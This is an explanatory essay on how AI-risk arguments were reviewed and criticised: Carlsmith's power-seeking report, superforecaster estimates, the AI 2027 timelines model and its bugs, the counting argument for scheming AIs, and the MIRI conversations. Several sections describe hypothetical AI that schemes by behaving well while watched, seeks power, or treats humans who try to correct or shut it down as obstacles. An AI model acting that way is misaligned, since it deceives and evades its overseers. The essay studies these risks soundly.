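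In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought the true figure was far higher. People like to look reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each premise a probability near 50%. Multiplying six premises at 50% gives 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% was close to the geometric mean of the two and worried that the multi-premise format had produced it.

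He argues that people are reluctant to give a premise a 95% probability even when the evidence supports it. They also misjudge what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true. If a predicted disaster has already reached its fourth stage, whoever predicted it probably understood something important, so the remaining stages should look much more likely. He adds that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, and multiplying the premises' probabilities leaves out that possibility.

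Eliezer Yudkowsky had named this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith discussed all three problems in the report. He added an appendix with a three-premise version, in which probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% also multiply to about 5%. He also included versions with premises that things will go well, which resulted in about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. These positive versions did not reassure Soares, because humanity survives in them if any one premise is true, so the bias still favours survival. He argued that a fair counterpart would list things that must all go right, and gave an example with three requirements at 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival.

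In a related point, Lifland argued that Carlsmith should ask which states of the world would be stable enough that nobody deploys a dangerous system, much as board game players often ask which positions would make them confident of winning. The six premises instead lead readers to imagine one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would take over. If 20 organisations can each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 5% chance of letting it out of control, a reader who pictures only one of them will see a fairly small risk, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Carlsmith replied that asking how likely humanity is to reach a good future would bring in too many subjects outside the report, including the misuse of well-behaved AI. But he agreed that he could have further emphasised the need to reach a state in which no actor deploys a dangerous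 system.

A small invented model shows how much the failure to update on earlier premises could matter. Suppose the world is either good or bad at handling dangerous technology, with equal probability. In a bad world, alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment each have an 80% chance of coming true, and in a good world each has a 20% chance. Someone who considers them one at a time will give each 50% and get

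0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

But if the first comes true, the world is probably a bad one, so the second should get 68%. If both come true, the third should get 76%:

0.5 × 0.68 × 0.76 = 26%

Ignoring the common cause halved the estimate. If Carlsmith had made a mistake of the same size, his 5% estimate should have been about 11%.

It is harder to show that he did make it. If probabilities drifted towards 50% regardless of the number of premises, his three-premise version should have come out much higher than the one with six. It came out slightly lower, at 4.6%. This is weak evidence in his favour, since he had tried to make the two versions consistent and admitted he was used to thinking in terms of six. Two reviewers' figures count against him. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Soares's multiply to 69%, below the 77% he got from three premises. Part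 of each gap may come from catastrophes that the premises exclude.

The number of premises also cannot explain most of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. In the three-premise version, Soares assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, while Carlsmith assigned 65%, 35% and 20%, so Soares's overall probability is still about 17 times Carlsmith's. They differ most on the last premise, that deployed misaligned systems would cause an existential catastrophe.

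Soares thought few systems would be capable enough to do $1 trillion of damage yet too weak to disempower humanity, so useful warning shots would be rare. He also expected people to waste any that occurred. Covid-19 had been a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he bet that governments would still not completely stop gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong public reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could readily imagine research bans and threats of war against countries that broke them.

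Carlsmith's general reply was that some arguments really are conjunctive. For example, nobody should give a high probability to being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. In his view, the skill is in dividing an argument into its natural parts, and if a hidden factor links several premises, the author should make it a premise too. He thought three premises was close to the minimum here, because AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. He asked Soares which common factors to consider, and suggested a very fast rise in capabilities and general incompetence in society's response as candidates.

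Kokotajlo had already proposed a consistency check in the comments on Carlsmith's LessWrong post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He argued that if APS systems arrived by 2035, there would be less time for alignment research, fewer warning shots and probably a faster rise in capabilities, and he put the chance of catastrophe in that case at about 50%. Even a 10% chance of APS systems arriving by then would account for Carlsmith's entire 5% risk estimate before 2036, leaving nothing for the next 34 years. Carlsmith accepted the method as a useful check but rejected the 50%. He doubted that early arrival implied such a rapid rise in capabilities, and he expected warning shots either way. Kokotajlo's comment had turned a general suspicion about multiplying probabilities into a specific claim the two could debate.

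### The superforecasters

A second group of reviewers came from Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the costs when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. The 21 superforecasters answered nearly the same questionnaire as the earlier reviewers, with an added question about the multiple-stage fallacy. They first worked alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and last updated their numbers in May 2023.

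Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares the superforecasters' median for each premise with his own figure, and gives the running product of each set.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, product so far | Superforecasters, product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
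| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave an overall probability of 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. But they thought it twice as likely as he did that people would have strong reasons to build APS systems and find them hard to align. Their estimates of the chance of $1 trillion of damage were close, at 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. But Carlsmith thought failures on that scale had a 40% chance of growing until humanity lost power altogether, and the superforecasters gave this 5%. They also disagreed on the last premise, but Carlsmith regarded that one as largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record matters less.

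The overall estimate of 1% is also five times the product of the medians. Soares's objection predicts such a gap, but the gap does not prove him right, because the median of several people's products can differ from the product of their medians. The answers also varied with the question. In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. They gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by then, half the chance they had given for APS systems by the same date. Carlsmith noted that the definitions differ, but was not sure that they differ enough to explain the gap. One superforecaster had given two forecasts, one for each of two readings of "strategic awareness", a term that Lifland and Thorstad had found unclear, and Carlsmith had to average them.

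Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions decades away, and he already knew that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did. He still counted the result, along with that of a separate tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, as some evidence against his view. A participant in that tournament commented that most superforecasters there had not engaged with the arguments in any depth, and that hardly anyone in the participant's own group had argued at all.

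A low estimate without a persuasive reason gives an author little to revise. Carlsmith suspected that good forecasters' skill lies partly in how they weigh each consideration, which may not show in what they write. If so, their estimates could be better than his without doing much to refine the argument.

### What changed in the text

The most visible change to the report came in May 2022, when Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note appears in the abstract, in the introduction and at the start of the section on probabilities. The rest of that section still uses the old numbers, which multiply to 5%.

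A reader can see that the author changed his mind but not which premise he changed it about. Raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 50%, high-impact failures from 65% to 75% and disempowerment from 40% to 60% would bring the total to 11%. So would raising timelines and incentives to 100% and one of the other premises slightly. A critic would answer these two revisions quite differently. The newer estimate therefore lacks the older one's main advantage, which was that critics could see the probability assigned to each premise.

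It is also unclear from the note whether the reviews had any effect. Seven of the twelve public reviewers gave estimates below his original 5%, but a few very high ones pull the average up to about 17%. He may have moved towards the pessimists because he found their reasons better, or he may have reacted to progress in AI.

Carlsmith did not make some of the revisions he had promised or said he was considering. In his reply to Soares, he said he had been thinking about changing his estimate for disempowerment, since disempowerment may be more likely in a world that has already suffered $1 trillion of damage, but the estimate is still 40%. He told one forum reader that he might give his range of low and high estimates more prominence in the main text, but it remains in a footnote. Another reader did not understand from the discussion of disempowerment why the loss of power would spread to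 everyone and be permanent. Carlsmith agreed that this part could use more argument, but it still lists eleven ways a system might gain power.

He did make some small edits in the spring of 2021. The number of the footnote with the range changed between two of his replies in the same discussion, and has changed again since. The note on a 2024 revision mentions only links and a typo.

Criticism before publication may have changed the report more than the solicited reviews did. Soares guessed that Carlsmith had added the appendix partly because of objections that Soares and colleagues had made to an earlier draft, and Carlsmith told a commenter that he meant it as a first step towards answering worries about multiple stages. If Soares is right, the largest identifiable improvement came partly from informal comments on a draft, before Open Philanthropy had asked anyone for a formal review.

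In March 2023, Carlsmith, in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, announced that he had edited the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an academic volume. Thorstad, who had given the lowest estimate of all the public reviewers, was one of its three editors. Oxford University Press published the book in 2025, about four years after the report's public draft. Cutting a report by more than half leaves little space for the extra argument that several reviewers wanted.

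Carlsmith dealt with one important objection outside his 2021 report, so people who read only that report will miss his response. He later wrote that broad arguments for AI risk rarely include a close analysis of an AI system's motives or of the trade-offs it would face in deciding whether to seek power, and that his 2021 report somewhat shared this flaw. He had tried to do better in his later report on scheming AIs. One reader replied that people had been making this criticism for a long time.

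### Time and delay

A long report takes a lot of work. This one has 184 footnotes, and besides Carlsmith's own work it involved comments from 22 people on earlier stages, at least 13 full reviews and the efforts of 21 superforecasters. Once so many people have responded to one set of premises, the author has a good reason to leave even a flawed premise alone. If Carlsmith had rewritten the premise about alignment difficulty in 2022, nobody could have compared the superforecasters' numbers with the earlier reviewers'.

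The reviews also arrived slowly. Aschenbrenner sent his in August 2021, but Lifland's was added to the public collection only in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. By then Carlsmith had already raised his estimate and prepared the shorter version.

Carlsmith based his 65% estimate on timelines mainly on his own judgement, informed by expert opinion and recent research at Open Philanthropy, and did not argue for it in the report. The research he cited included a draft report that his colleague Ajeya Cotra had released in September 2020. Cotra estimated when AI could transform the economy by comparing the computation needed to train such a system with quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, and then estimating when someone could afford that much computation. Her median date was around 2050.

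In August 2022 Cotra moved that date to around 2040 in a forum post, partly because she was now using a more specific and somewhat lower bar for what would count as transformative. She did not have to rebuild the original model or wait for reviewers. Her post gave her reasons as well as the new date, whereas Carlsmith's note three months earlier had given only a number.

Because the update was a separate post, anyone who opened only the 2020 draft would still find the old date. The change also affects Carlsmith's report, which had relied on the draft. An earlier date for transformative AI is a reason to raise the probability that APS systems will be possible by 2070, but the report's timelines premise still stands at 65%.

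## What public criticism on the forums corrects

Carlsmith and Cotra changed their own numbers when they saw fit. A forum critic who finds a mistake has to persuade the author to correct it, and the chance of success depends heavily on the kind of mistake.

Some errors can be checked even by people who disagree about everything else. They can redo a calculation, run the code to see whether a graph matches its model, or open the source to see whether a quotation is accurate. A conceptual error is a fault in the reasoning, usually a premise that does not support its conclusion. Looking something up rarely settles it, because the two sides may disagree about what would count as support. If Owen had multiplied 0.8, 0.05 and 0.5 and got 0.2, Marta could have corrected him in one line, but she has no such way to correct his choice of 0.05.

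The forums have a well-documented case of each. In 2025, a physicist criticized in detail the forecasting model behind "AI 2027", a widely read scenario. In 2024, two researchers argued against the claim that training will tend to produce deceptive AI systems.

### The curve behind "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its several authors, who work together as the AI Futures Project, include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had both reviewed Carlsmith's report, and the writer Scott Alexander. It otherwise resembles a long report. It came with research supplements and simulation code, and the team said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text beforehand.

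One supplement, mainly by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task a company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends a trend in AI systems' 80% time horizons, measured by the evaluation group METR. An AI's 80% time horizon is how long people take to do the longest software tasks that the AI can complete 80% of the time. The forecast started from a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, and Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough.

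The forecasters gave most of their weight, in roughly equal shares, to two growth curves. On the first, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. On the second, which they called superexponential, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. They described this curve only in words. The equation comes from titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The first *n* doublings take

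4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large *n* becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months, so the curve passes through infinitely many doublings in less than four years. Rearranging the equation gives the horizon after *t* months:

15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58)

The table compares the two curves, with a working year counted as 2,000 hours. It leaves out a further speedup that the model adds because AI systems will help with AI research.

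| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

### What titotal found

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, posted the critique on the EA Forum on 19 June 2025 and on LessWrong as well. It was almost as long as the write-up it criticised and included about a dozen original graphs.

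The first complaint was that the starting horizon hardly matters, because the date at which the curve becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%. A Reddit user had already shown this by running the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. By the equation above, starting 60 billion times lower delays Lifland's ten-year threshold by only about eight months, from month 37 to month 45. The forecasters had not explained why they chose 10% or put any uncertainty on it.

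One of their arguments for the curve counted against it. They had noted that companies used to wait longer before releasing a finished model, perhaps seven months for GPT-4 compared with one month for Grok 3, and took this as a sign that progress was accelerating. But shrinking delays make progress look faster than it was on a graph drawn by release date. If a company finishes two models 24 months apart and releases the first after seven months and the second after one, the releases are only 18 months apart.

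titotal also ran the research speedup backwards. The model multiplies the pace of AI research by a factor that starts at about 1.1 and grows as AI improves. Extended into the past, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by between 3% and 30%. And because the forecasters applied the speedup to every curve, the one they called exponential grew faster than that too.

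Their second and preferred method started from the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. In the write-up, they fitted a curve to past scores and got a date between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal found that the code never used this result and instead used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement. Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031.

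The authors had also shared a graph of the accelerating trend on their website and social media. Alexander had called it AI 2027's prediction, but no version of the model had produced it. The caption gave each doubling as 15% easier, though the model used 10%, and the graph placed one AI system at 30 minutes instead of 15.

Anyone with the code and enough time could check all of this, but titotal's last major objection raised a question of judgment. He drew two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, that fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well. One becomes infinite by 2030, while the other has reached a horizon of only a few months by then. Nobody disputed the arithmetic, but people disagreed about what a forecaster should do when the data fit such different curves about equally well.

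Some of titotal's criticisms were weak. He mocked the forecasters for guessing the highest score AI could reach on RE-Bench, and showed that a curve fitted without the guess levels off almost at once. Lifland answered that this curve levels off at about 0.5, although known solutions already score 1.0. titotal also overlooked a table in the write-up that gave the forecasters' RE-Bench dates, and wrote that they had left the dates out. When they pointed this out, he added a marked correction and an apology.

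It is unclear whether any pre-publication reviewers noticed these problems. When a LessWrong user asked whether they had caught the insensitivity to the starting horizon, someone with access to the drafts replied that finding out would mean going through all the Google Docs comments on about ten versions. At least one reader had publicly examined the code before titotal did. *The practical value of flawed models* is by that reader, who had found the accelerating curve suspicious enough to set its probability to nearly zero, but missed how strange it was and several of the other flaws. titotal was the kind of outsider who adds more than another regular would in the invented forum described earlier. He claimed no expertise in AI, but he builds models for a living and expects them to reproduce the past.

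### What the authors conceded

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo less than five hours after the post appeared, though titotal had already shown him a draft. He conceded that the graph did not represent the model and that the argument about release dates should be removed. He also agreed to explain that the forecasters had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement and that the "exponential" case speeds up once AI helps with research. The group awarded titotal $500 under its scheme to reward people who found mistakes.

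Lifland did not think titotal's critique undermined the main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. He wrote that he and his colleagues had not had time to look deeply into the section on the research speedup, but that the effect seemed intuitively reasonable.

That section contained the clue to the most expensive mistake titotal had found. The explanation came in December 2025, more than five months later, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Lifland had meant the code to interpolate the extra speed that AI provides, which is the multiplier minus one. Instead it interpolated the multiplier itself. With a multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once a superhuman coder exists, the two methods give very different values at the halfway point:

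As coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

As intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The mistake also explains the model's strange results for the past, since the coded version can fall below 1, which would mean that AI tools had slowed research down. titotal had noticed these results and blamed an unjustified equation, and Lifland's group found the cause while preparing its reply. Correcting the mistake made the model's median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. Together with fixes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few that the group found itself, the correction moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland had commented in June that the critique would not significantly move the group's overall median, but he later added a note that it plausibly would.

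The authors found another bug in the graph. They had meant each doubling of the horizon to get 15% easier, but the code made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier. They apologised, but pointed out that the real model's curve would have been lower in 2025, which would have made the new results they had publicised look like stronger evidence for their view.

The authors corrected the original pages. According to the LessWrong version of their reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they fixed the misplaced point by July, revised the graph, and marked their significant edits to the write-up. They also added a statement that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. A note dated 22 November 2025 on the main website explains that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely and that their median dates were later.

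In the dispute about the shape of the curve, the forecasters agreed that their original case for superexponential growth had been underdeveloped, but on reflection they decided it deserved more weight than the 45% Lifland had used. They argued that an AI better than people at every coding task would succeed however long the task would take a person, so its time horizon would be infinite. A trend can reach infinity after a finite amount of progress only if it grows faster than an exponential. titotal had found an infinite horizon absurd, since it seemed to mean a task that would take a person forever. The forecasters thought the disagreement arose partly because some people use "time horizon" for how long a task takes a human and others use it for how hard the task is in itself.

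They also answered the 15-nanosecond example. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time. With the same 10%, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling, so the absurd result disappears. This answers the objection about starting points well, but it gives no reason to choose 10% over 5%, or this curve over titotal's alternative. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) still reported strong disagreement about how superexponential the trend should be, and said it could lead to vastly different predictions. By then they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

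### The repaired model and the forecast

AI Futures Project replaced the whole model at the end of December 2025. The simulation in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins in 2012, so the group can compare it with what has already happened, as titotal had done with the old model. The new model no longer uses RE-Bench. It keeps the accelerating curve, but by default each doubling now gets 8% easier instead of 10%.

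With Lifland's median settings, the old model's accelerating curve predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. About two years of the delay came from the new model's assumption that AI assistance would speed up research less before that point. New estimates for various settings added about a year. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about another year, as did counting the computing power that experiments need as well as researchers' labour. The bug titotal had exposed accounts for only part of the two years. The old model had also assumed, without its authors realising it, that software improvements do not get harder to find.

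Public criticism did well by these standards. It exposed real errors, the authors corrected them, and the next model was better built. The forecasts then moved earlier again. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

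Their main reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the "AI 2027" story. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the repaired model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the model had been wrong and that they did not yet know why.

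The largest single change in the December 2025 model reduced the early speedup from AI research assistance, but within a year that speedup had turned out larger than the model allowed. The old code was still wrong, because it implied that AI tools had once slowed research down. Fixing it was right even though the error had happened to push the date in the right direction. A critic can show that a model does not do what its authors intended, and the authors can fix it, without either of them learning how fast AI will improve. titotal had declined to offer his own forecast and advised people to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The group's dates moved years later and then years earlier in 19 months, which somewhat supports that advice.

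### The counting argument

Carlsmith's long report "Scheming AIs", from November 2023, is about scheming, a danger he had covered only briefly in his report on power-seeking. A schemer is an AI that behaves well during training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

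One of his arguments compares the number of possible schemers with the number of possible systems that are not schemers. In its strict form, it goes roughly like this:

1. A system that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score highly in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score highly, because good behaviour now is a means to whatever it wants later.
3. So there are more possible high-scoring schemers than high-scoring systems of other kinds.
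4. Other things being equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Many different goals would lead a system to behave perfectly in training if it thought that this would get it deployed. It might want to cover the Moon in solar panels, for example, or to prove theorems for a million years. Far fewer goals amount to simply wanting to do its assigned tasks well.

Carlsmith relied more on what he called the hazy version of the counting argument. On this version, there seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a reason to think that training will avoid them all. The hazy version has no rule for turning a count into a probability, which makes it easier to believe and harder to refute.

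### The comparison with overfitting

The most prominent criticism was *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), published on 27 February 2024, about 15 weeks after the report. The paper used the report's reasoning to reach a conclusion known to be false.

A neural network overfits when it handles its training examples correctly but fails on new ones. Suppose a network has learned to answer yes-or-no questions and is given 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, all consistent with perfect performance in training, and only one is entirely correct. Networks trained on plenty of data usually do much better than chance on new questions, though anyone who reasoned by counting would expect them to do no better. Belrose and Pope therefore concluded that counting possibilities gives no information about which one training will produce. They also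 wrote an overfitting counterpart to the hazy version of the argument.

They traced the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them equal probabilities. The rule gives contradictory answers depending on how one describes the possibilities. In a standard example from philosophy, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre. If all side lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimetres. If all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth do. The description of the factory doesn't settle which assumption to use, just as a list of possible goals doesn't settle how much weight each should get.

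Belrose and Pope's third argument was against the idea that an AI has an inner goal distinct from its behaviour. If people attribute goals to a system to summarise what it does, training has no separate store of goals to draw from. They concluded that the probability of scheming was perhaps 0.1% or less, about 250 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate.

### The replies

Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub, replied that this was not the counting argument he believed in. He thought people should count the settings of a network's weights that produce each behaviour, not the behaviours themselves.

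Suppose, for example, that a network is a row of 20 switches. A simple rule that needs only five switches in particular positions leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings produce it. A complicated rule that needs 15 switches in particular positions leaves five free, so only 32 settings produce it. Setting the switches at random is therefore 1,024 times as likely to produce the simple rule as the complicated one. If simple rules tend to work on new examples, this count predicts that networks will generalise, as they do. In that case, the comparison with overfitting refutes the argument that counts behaviours but not the one that counts settings.

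The amended argument depends on how complicated scheming is. Suppose there are 1,000 possible scheming goals and one goal that the developers intended. If each scheming goal requires particular settings for five more switches than the intended goal does, scheming is about 31 times as likely as the intended goal, because 1,000 ÷ 2⁵ ≈ 31. If each requires 15 more, the intended goal is about 33 times as likely as scheming. Nobody has measured the corresponding number of extra settings in a real network, and training does not choose settings at random. Hubinger's reply showed that one refutation did not cover every counting argument, but it did not provide that number.

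Another commenter agreed with Belrose and Pope that the strict version was very weak, because it treats all goals as equally likely. This commenter thought the hazy version was stronger but still weak evidence, since nearly identical arguments about deep learning had led to false conclusions. Someone else objected to this comparison, arguing that researchers had spent years finding ways to prevent overfitting, so present-day success does not show that people were wrong to expect the problem, and that nobody yet has the corresponding techniques for scheming. This is a fair point about the order of events, but large networks often generalise well even without special measures against overfitting.

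A researcher can detect overfitting by testing a network on examples held back from training, but a schemer would pass that test because it behaves well whenever it thinks someone is checking. So good results on new examples show that counting arguments are misleading about overfitting, but they don't directly show that training avoids schemers.

Carlsmith also replied in the comments on LessWrong, then copied his reply to the EA Forum. He welcomed the post, wrote that arguments about scheming had received far too little direct attention, and added that it would be very good news if they all failed. One of his two objections, which readers can check against his report, was that the post had not covered all the main arguments. Counting arguments treat training as a choice among finished systems, but two other arguments in his report concern the path training takes. One is that a system might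 pick up a long-term goal by accident and start scheming once it understood its situation. The other is that training might more easily turn a system with a slightly wrong goal into a schemer than finish correcting the goal.

His other objection restated the hazy version. Some very capable systems that understand their situation and score extremely well in training would be schemers and others would not, and he knew of no strong reason to think that training picks only non-schemers. Belrose and Pope thought the probability of scheming should be tiny without a positive reason to expect it. Both sides were saying what to believe when evidence is lacking, and they disagreed about who had to provide it.

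### What became of the exchange

Hardly anyone defended the strict version of the counting argument, which gives all goals equal weight, so the discussion came close to settling that point. The report had not relied mainly on that version. People had also learned to ask what exactly a counting argument counts. The discussion made little progress on how much weight scheming deserves by default, or on whether networks have goals apart from their behaviour.

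Experiments could do more than the comments did. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the system often ignored it and ran to the right. So training can instil a goal that nobody intended, which is evidence against Belrose and Pope's optimism. But the unintended goal was similar to the intended one, so the result also weakens the idea that training is a random draw from all possible goals. Carlsmith thought empirical work was the most promising source of evidence about scheming.

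Nobody seems to have written an account of the exchange that both sides accept. Later writers have returned to the subject. *Counting arguments in AI safety* links to the 2024 critique and defines the general pattern as reasoning that, because there are many more Xs than Ys, one should expect Xs unless there is a strong reason to expect Ys. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges draws a comparison with creationists, who calculate that working proteins are a vanishingly small fraction of possible ones and conclude that evolution could not have found them. Carlsmith does not appear to have revised "Scheming AIs" in response to the critique, so someone who reads only the report will see the counting argument without the objection about overfitting.

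| | "AI 2027" timelines model | Counting argument for scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed public objection | about 11 weeks after publication | about 15 weeks after publication |
| Author's first reply | under 5 hours, after seeing a draft | in the comments, soon after the post |
| Full written response | more than 5 months later | apparently none |
| Correction in the original text | yes, with marked edits | apparently none |

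Two cases cannot establish a rule, and both targets were far better known than most forum posts. In the first case, though, the authors fixed almost every checkable mistake while becoming more confident of the premise their critic most disliked. Differences in goodwill or audience size cannot explain this contrast, because the authors, the critic and the model were the same throughout.

### Criticism without a long document

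Both critiques responded to long documents, and both were long posts rather than comments. titotal could find the interpolation problem only because the forecast's code, about 300 lines long, was public. Belrose and Pope could build a parallel argument step by step because Carlsmith had numbered his steps. If he had only remarked in a comment that scheming seemed likely because so many goals lead to it, a critic would first have had to work out what he meant. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* argues that the way to get thoughtful critiques is to post the wrong answer at length and then listen.

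The length of a piece makes little difference to whether critics can correct simple factual mistakes, because they need only a definite claim to check, such as a graph or a number. When Alexander posted a graph of 50% time horizons labelled as 80% horizons, titotal told him and he fixed it. Kokotajlo recalled noticing that a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI put the cost of running a transformative AI 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above the cost of running GPT-4. He challenged the figure in the comments, and the two had what he called a productive exchange.

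Threads can also clear up confusions that no document has addressed. Under titotal's post, Ben West asked which better model people should base their decisions on, if this one was so poor. A commenter called JWS replied that a bad model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. JWS turned out to mean a formal, quantified model, while West meant any basis for a decision, including intuition. West apologised for the confusion. The whole discussion took less than two days, and an exchange of reports would almost certainly have taken longer.

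On the same afternoon another commenter, Gregory Lewis, quoted titotal's advice to choose plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. Lifland realised that he basically agreed, at least about when advanced AI would arrive. He had not mentioned this in his long reply to the critique two days earlier. Because he had a longer document to write, the agreement was included in the December response, which gave the same advice and added that a robust plan must also work if AI arrives soon. West and JWS had no such document, so readers have to look in the comments for what they worked out about the word "model".

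## Whether long reply chains end disagreements

Ben West and JWS cleared up their confusion quickly because it came only from using the word "model" in two senses. People who disagree about how the world works may argue for months without agreeing, but they may still find out which claim divides them, as Marta and Owen did. People who only read the exchange may also change their minds. After the debate over counting arguments, neither side had changed its position, but readers had a better idea of what to ask about such arguments.

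### The MIRI conversations

Probably the best-documented long exchange about AI risk took place in late 2021 in chat channels that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set up. Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the alignment researchers Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. Nate Soares moderated the debates with Ngo, and Ajeya Cotra and several others joined in.

MIRI's index dates the conversations from 5 September to 27 November. MIRI left the logs almost unedited and posted them on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the EA Forum and its own blog. A reader pointed out in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA Discussion*, the thread that closed the series, that they ran to 198,846 words by LessWrong's count. That is about 13 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

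These chats were structured like a reply chain. Their conditions were better than those of most chains, because the participants had agreed to take part, had set time aside, and knew the subject well.

Yudkowsky and Ngo argued mainly about how hard it is to align an AI that could carry out a "pivotal act", an action that stops any later AI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky thought a plan powerful enough to do this must come from a process that searches possible futures and selects actions that lead to a chosen result. He called this consequentialism and considered it very dangerous by default, because a system that is good at getting round obstacles will tend to treat people who try to correct it as another obstacle.

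Soares compared such a plan to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target through fog and mirrors. The laser needs ways to refocus and redirect its beam, but its makers want those to fail in the one case where the fog or mirror is a human trying to switch the system off or point it elsewhere.

Ngo suggested that less general systems might do enough alignment research to help, or that a system might only describe plans and leave people to carry them out. Yudkowsky answered that research good enough to save the world is dangerous however the system does it, and that a plan nobody fully understands can kill people even if humans execute it. He considered it a contradiction to ask for weak, safe systems that do such powerful work.

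Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how fast AI's impact would grow. Christiano expected a "soft takeoff", in which companies steadily scale up technology they essentially already have, and its impact grows gradually and predictably over decades. Yudkowsky expected a "hard takeoff". He thought nobody yet knew how to build artificial general intelligence, and that once somebody figured it out, the AI would quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

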